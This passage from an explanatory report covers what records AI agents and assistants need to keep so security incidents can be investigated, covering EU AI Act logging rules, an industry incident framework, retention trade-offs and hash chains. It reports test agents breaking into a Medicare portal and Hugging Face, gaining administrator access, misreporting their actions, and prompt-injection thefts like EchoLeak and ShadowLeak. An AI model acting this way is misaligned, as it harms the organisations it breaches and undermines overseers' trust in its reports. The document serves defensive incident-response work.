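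This is one practitioner's account, and it gives no counts. Companies that hire outside investigators may have worse logs than those that handle incidents themselves, and LevelBlue benefits if readers worry about their logs. Wityak says firewall records are often the clearest evidence of what data left, but she probably overrates them, since they don't include the contents without decryption. Still, her account of companies misjudging their own logging is consistent with the seeded tests of Microsoft's products.

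The dates of the three cases above show how little time would have been left before a typical log deleted the relevant entries. The last two columns are calculated for hypothetical logs that keep entries for 30 and 90 days.

| Case | First known event | When word got out | Interval | 30-day log | 90-day log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 10 September, by email to the agency | 83 days | Expired | 7 days left |
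| Copilot and labelled emails | 21 January 2026 | 18 February, in public | 28 days | 2 days left | 62 days left |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 | 30 July, in public | 91–120 days | Expired | Expired |

Anthropic may have told the three organisations before it told the public, and Microsoft may have warned some customers privately, so those affected may have had more time to check their records than the public dates suggest. Mondaq's comparison suggests that companies check which of an agent's records would still exist after 90 days. Records kept for that long would still have covered the Medicare intrusion, with a week left, but not the oldest of Anthropic's intrusions.

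OpenAI's delay was not unusual compared with the Australian government's own. Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* describes security firm Adaca's analysis of almost 4,800 breach notifications, which found that government bodies took an average of 108 days to notify the privacy regulator. Adaca's founder says that government typically discovers a breach only after 100 days, so much of the delay may come before anyone knows about the breach.

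OpenAI says it has shortened its own delay. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unintended way, and that this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. That is far shorter than 83 days, but it is a single case that the alarm caught, so it doesn't show how long the delay would be if the alarm missed an intrusion.

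### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations that its agents had been involved in security incidents affecting them. That count depends on both how often agents misbehave and how likely someone is to find each case, and nobody knows that likelihood. A count of 100 would mean about 111 affected organisations in all if OpenAI's review finds nine in ten of them, and 1,000 if it finds one in ten.

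OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A developer that kept fewer transcripts, or never searched them, would report fewer incidents and could appear safer than OpenAI.

Incidents may seem to happen mostly in tests partly because test records are kept longer. Mondaq points out that the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute between 21 July and 4 August all occurred in evaluations rather than ordinary commercial use. Weaker safeguards during tests are an obvious reason, but OpenAI also still had transcripts of its June tests in August, whereas it normally keeps customers' prompts and outputs for about a month, if at all. If a customer's agent had done the same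 thing in June, a search in August might have found nothing.

Surveys also miss undetected incidents, because people can report only what they have noticed. VentureBeat cites one in which 47% of senior security staff had seen AI agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways. Information Age cites another in which nearly every organisation had seen AI tools reach sensitive data beyond their intended scope, yet only 12% of Australian firms said they could detect this as it happened. The surveys probably asked different questions. If Wityak's clients are typical, some of that 12% are also mistaken about what they can detect.

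Statisticians can sometimes estimate the number of unseen cases by comparing two independent searches. Suppose OpenAI's review finds 100 affected organisations, outside researchers find 40, and 20 are on both lists. OpenAI found half of the researchers' 40, which suggests that it found about half of all cases and that the total is around 200. The two lists together contain 120 organisations, so about 80 would be on neither list.

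The estimate would probably be too low for AI incidents. An agent that makes thousands of clumsy requests is easy to find in both OpenAI's transcripts and public traces, so the two lists would overlap more than they would if the searches were independent. The method also assumes that every case has some chance of appearing on each list, but an intrusion that left no surviving record can't appear on either.

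## Rules and proposals on what to record, and their costs

No statistical method can count an intrusion that left no record, so someone has to decide beforehand what an AI system will record and how long to keep the records. European Union law sets some of these requirements, and an industry group and two teams of researchers have published more detailed lists of what to record. None of these was written for the incidents described so far, so those incidents are a fair test of them.

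### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logging, and they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires these systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

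Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's duty covers only logs "under their control", and other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, has until 2 August 2028. The Act will cover a system already on the market by its deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule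 applies to systems meant for public authorities.

These articles would have covered few of the incidents described so far, even if they had been in force. Answering questions about an employee's email is not one of the listed uses, although the Act might cover the same assistant if an employer used it to rank job applicants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running in OpenAI's own tests.

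For systems covered by the Act, Article 12 mostly states the purposes of logging and leaves open which fields to record. It does not mention full prompts, model outputs or identifier bindings. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a proposal for reporting attacks on AI agents, adds that the three articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or delegation. A company that saved only the time, model version and error code of each run might claim to comply, but its log would be about as unhelpful as Azure's native log was in the two-configuration example.

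The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Here Article 12 requires logs to record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require the input to be recorded when a search finds no match, so the logs may not contain the input someone used to fool the system into missing a face.

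The general rule can be read more strictly, because an event can be "relevant" to identifying a risk even if the Act doesn't name it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide for engineers reads Article 12 as calling for a log of each use of the model, version numbers for the data, and a run number that lets someone retrace how the model was made. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. The technical standards that might settle this are late, which is one of the reasons Legal 500 reports for the postponement.

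Six months is a useful minimum for keeping logs. It would have covered the 83 days before Services Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion and, narrowly, the five months between Aim's discovery of EchoLeak and its publication. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may still be too short when an attacker plants a compromise gradually.

The words "under their control" matter more in a case like ShadowLeak. If Deep Research were a high-risk system, the employer would have to keep its own logs, which did not contain the outgoing request, and OpenAI would have to keep its logs, which might contain it. Article 26(6) does not entitle the employer to read OpenAI's logs.

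Article 73 of the Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, and Pustozerova and colleagues say it kept its original date of August 2026. On paper, providers must therefore report incidents at least 16 months before they must keep the logs needed to explain them. This may have little effect at first, because the rules for classing a system as high-risk were also postponed. A flaw like EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated and Microsoft fixed, would trigger the reporting duty only if someone was harmed.

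### What the standards ask for

The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is much more specific. It is a voluntary framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS. It lists ten types of telemetry (data that a system sends out about its own operation), including model requests, tool calls, the steps of an agent's work, the documents an assistant retrieves, and deployments and shutdowns. It also lists twelve attributes to record, which the table groups by their use to an investigator.

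| Attributes in the framework | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Time; trace or session number | Ordering events and matching entries from different systems |
| Identity of the user or machine | Finding out who acted |
| Full prompt; full output | Finding injected instructions and leaked data |
| Retrieved documents | Finding the email or page that carried the instructions |
| Tool calls | Finding what the agent did, including outgoing requests |
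| Model name and version | Checking which model answered |
| Token count; response time; confidence score; measures of drift | Noticing unusual use, such as bulk copying |

A company that recorded all this would have had most of the evidence of a ShadowLeak-type theft, provided its own software ran the agent. It could still have failed to trace the simulated bank transfer to the bill, because a session number links two entries to the same run but doesn't identify "in-3" as the bill. The framework sets no retention period but advises companies to choose one when they design the system. It acknowledges that limited resources may force them to keep less.

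The Coalition for Secure AI framework's division of responsibilities suits hosted assistants less well. It makes providers responsible for securing the model and its servers, and customers responsible for detecting incidents. ShadowLeak's victims could not have done this, because the provider held the best evidence. The framework's advice to settle each party's role in the contract would help if the contract also gave the customer access to the provider's records.

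OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI make it optional to record the content of prompts, outputs and tool calls. A developer could follow the conventions exactly and still lack the full prompt and output that the Coalition calls essential. This suits the many developers who only want to know whether their software works, but a system with standard telemetry may not have kept what security staff need.

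The framework also contains sample playbooks, which are step-by-step plans for responding to an attack. The one for prompt injection runs as follows:

1. Software scans the user's input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates.
2. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends.
3. If it finds something, the next step depends on the source. For user input, the company suspends the session and a person reviews the prompts. For a retrieved document, the company checks it more strictly, ranks it lower or removes content from it. For the agent's configuration, the company takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
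4. The security team receives an alert with the trace.
5. The company records the full details in its register of threats.

The EchoLeak email evaded Copilot's detector, so a search for known templates would probably have missed it too. The playbook would then have ended without an entry in the register for an analyst to find later.

If the scan had caught the email, step 3 might have destroyed evidence, because it lets the company remove the hostile text before anyone has copied it. Elsewhere in the framework, responders are supposed to make forensic copies before they contain an attack, but this playbook has no such step. It also has no step for reviewing the agent's recent tool calls to see whether it had already obeyed the instructions. A company that adopts the sample could easily add both steps.

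### What researchers ask for

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it. The report can be short and redacted, but the records developers keep should be complete and cover three kinds of information.

Activity logs should cover every component, including any filter between the mailbox and the model. The filter's log would show whether the filter scanned a hostile email and let it through or never received it, two faults that need different repairs.

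System documentation should include a log of changes for each new version. In the EchoLeak case, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have details of the changes to Copilot's injection defences, as well as the email, the intermediate prompts and the output, so that they can judge whether Microsoft's patch dealt with the cause. They also ask for the exact version and settings, which anyone trying to reproduce the incident would need.

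Information about tools should cover how the agent gained access (with the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account it created) and the tool's state before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The activity log may not contain all of this. For example, an agent's saved browser snapshots might not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

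Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to compile a list of 17 elements to record. Because they are concerned with attacks, they add three things that Ezell and colleagues cover only briefly or leave out: everything the agent reads from and writes to memory, the chain of delegation, and the messages and trust boundaries between agents. If the logs had recorded the identity and chain of delegation of each of OpenAI's agents, investigators would not have needed to match messages to transcripts to find out which agent sent each one.

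The list also separates what the design allowed from what happened. An agent may have twenty tools but use only two, or a person may approve a payment that the agent had permission to make alone. An investigator who had only the configuration could wrongly conclude that nobody had approved the payment.

Too much low-level detail can also be unhelpful. A log may record where on a web page an agent clicked, but not that it clicked "approve", which is what matters. Pustozerova and colleagues regard translating low-level events into meaningful actions as an unsolved problem, along with deciding which elements logs should be required to include.

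Both lists rest on expert judgement. Neither team tested which fields change investigators' findings by giving them records with and without each field. The bank-transfer experiment did this for a single field, the identifier binding, and found a large effect. "Data provenance", one of the 17 elements, could include such bindings, but its description doesn't mention them. A company might therefore record where every document came from and still be unable to tell which document "in-3" referred to.

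### A minimal record of one agent action

The next table combines these proposals into a small record of one action, the agent opening a web page in the supplier example. The entries are invented.

| Question | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When, and in what order? | Time, run number, action number | 14:02:07 UTC, run 8841, action 6 |
| Who acted? | The particular copy of the agent | Purchasing assistant, copy 12 |
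| On whose authority? | Who set the task, whose permissions the agent used, any approval, and an identifier for the credential | Employee 417, that employee's permissions, no approval, credential 93 |
| From which input? | Each input the model had, with its label, record number and fingerprint, and the labels the agent cited | "in-1" is the question, "in-3" is email 5520; the agent cited "in-3" |
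| With which model version? | Versions of the model, its standing instructions and its filters | Model 4.2, instructions 17, filter 9 |
| To what destination? | The tool, the machine that ran it, and the full address or recipient | Browser, provider's servers, full web address |
| With what result? | Success or refusal, data sent and received, and a reference to the response | Page returned, 0.3 KB sent, 48 KB received, response 7719 |

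The software that carries out the tool call should write this record, because an agent may misreport what it did, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

Each field addresses a failure in an earlier case. The copy number would have distinguished agents that shared a credential. The input field lists everything the model received, so an investigator would not have to rely on the agent's citations. In the simulated bank, those citations omitted the injected text for every successful attack. In a case like ShadowLeak, the destination field would hold the attacker's full address, including any data the agent had put in it.

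The credential field holds an identifier instead of the credential itself, because anyone who broke into a log of working tokens could use them. Pustozerova and colleagues list "authentication tokens" among the things to record, but an identifier is enough to show which credential an agent used and which one to cancel.

This minimal record identifies email 5520 but does not contain the email's text, so if the attacker deletes the email, nobody can show that it held an instruction. The record also omits changes to the agent's settings, which need an administrative log like the one that proved unreliable in Copilot Studio. It would be nearly useless for detecting model extraction, because the extractor may use no tools and the evidence is in payment details and patterns across accounts.

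### The case for keeping less

Attacks are rare, so nearly everything in a full log concerns people who did nothing wrong. If 1 session in 100,000 is an attack, a company that wants the text of 10 attacks has to keep the text of 999,990 ordinary sessions. Some of these will contain medical worries, complaints about a manager or a draft resignation. They also include messages from outsiders, such as the supplier, who don't know that the assistant read their email. Under the data minimisation principle in European data-protection law, a company should hold no more personal data than its purpose needs, but a purpose as broad as "in case of an attack" could justify keeping almost anything.

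A full log is also worth stealing. An assistant selects the most relevant messages and files for each question, so its log combines material that the company otherwise keeps in separate places with separate permissions. An attacker who can read the log does not need prompt injection to get this material. The danger is realistic, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the system that held their messages.

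Lawyers have their own reasons to prefer short retention. A court or regulator can demand any records a company has kept, and these may show that staff saw a warning and did not act on it, as OpenAI's records did for 27 June. A company that deletes everything after a month avoids this. It also keeps clients' secrets out of other people's lawsuits, which a law firm or hospital may be obliged to do.

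Pustozerova and colleagues point out that, where reporting is compulsory, someone could attack a company just to force confidential information into the report. They also note that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting. As a counterexample, they cite European aviation, where the law requires reports but removes names and protects the people who make them from punishment.

Storage cost is a weaker argument, at least for text. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions in a run and the model reads 400 KB before each one. A full log of the run takes about 8 MB, and a minimal record of 1 KB per action takes 20 KB. At 10,000 runs a day, six months of full logs take up about 14.6 terabytes, and six months of minimal records take up about 37 gigabytes. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the full logs cost about $290 a month and the minimal records less than a dollar.

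Searching logs costs far more than storing them. At the same storage price, the 50 petabytes that OpenAI is reviewing would cost about $1 million a month to store, whereas the review costs over $500,000 a day. A company can put off paying for a search until it has a reason to run one, but only if it kept the logs.

The privacy argument against keeping everyone's full text for long periods seems right. The argument is weaker against the minimal record, but even that can do harm, since a list of the addresses an employee's assistant opened could reveal a visit to a clinic's booking page. Deleting evidence also creates legal problems where the law requires an organisation to report a breach unless it can disprove one.

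### Ways of keeping less, and what each one loses

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an incident needs investigation. The initial period would be longer for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions, or are exposed to dangerous information. They accept that some customers will have zero data retention, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce misuse. The weakness is that an extension depends on someone reporting a problem before the initial period ends, and nobody would have had a reason to extend a 30-day period for the Medicare transcript.

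Redaction removes details such as names and account numbers and keeps the rest of the log. If the software blanks them out, an investigator can't tell whether the name in an email is also the name in an outgoing address. Replacing each value with a consistent code, so that one customer is always "Person 14", preserves the match. But an attacker can have the agent encode the name before sending it, and redaction software may not recognise the encoded version. The log would then still contain the personal data, but without the link to "Person 14" that an investigator needs. It is safer to redact the copy that a company discloses, as long as the original still exists.

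For reports that many people will read, Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains a good number of incidents. Such reports can show trends, but nobody could reconstruct a particular attack from them.

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. If the log holds the hash of email 5520 and the email is still in the mailbox, an investigator can prove that this exact text reached the model. The text can't be recovered from the hash if the email is gone. Investigators also can't use hashes to search for variants of a known attack, because nearly identical emails have completely different hashes.

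Hashes also protect short values poorly. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit account numbers, so a computer that hashes a billion a second can try them all in 10 seconds and find the match. A keyed hash can't be calculated without a secret key, so it stops everyone except the key holders from doing this.

Sealed access means keeping the full text encrypted and opening it only for a stated reason. A company might divide the key between its head of security and its data-protection officer, so that neither could read the log alone. Ezell and colleagues recommend a related arrangement for sensitive parts of an AI system. Outside investigators would work on the developer's premises, much as the METR and Redwood reviewers did at OpenAI.

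Sealing preserves the evidence but makes it harder to discover attacks that nobody suspects. To find the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have had to unseal nearly all its old runs. Software could scan the text before sealing, but it would find only the kinds of attack it could recognise at the time.

The remaining worry is that someone changes the log. Pustozerova and colleagues want the agent's full context in tamper-proof storage, since compromised agents may try to hide what they did. A common technique is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

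hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every later one. An investigator who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 40.

This makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it. But an attacker who controls the whole log can still alter entry 40 and recalculate every hash after it, or cut off the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain that looks intact. To catch this, the company has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the attacker cannot reach, such as an outside auditor. If it does so every hour, the attacker can rewrite at most the last hour unnoticed.

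A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If an agent falsifies a tool call before it reaches the log, the chain will preserve the false version. An event that the system never recorded, like the file accesses missing from Copilot's audit log, leaves no break in the chain.

Removing an entry from a permanent chain breaks every link after it, so a company that needs to delete personal data can store the text separately and put only its keyed hash in the chain. It can then delete an email's text after 30 days, or when the law requires, and still verify the chain. An investigator who arrives in the third month could prove that the agent read email 5520 just before it opened the attacker's page, but would need another copy of the email to learn what it said.
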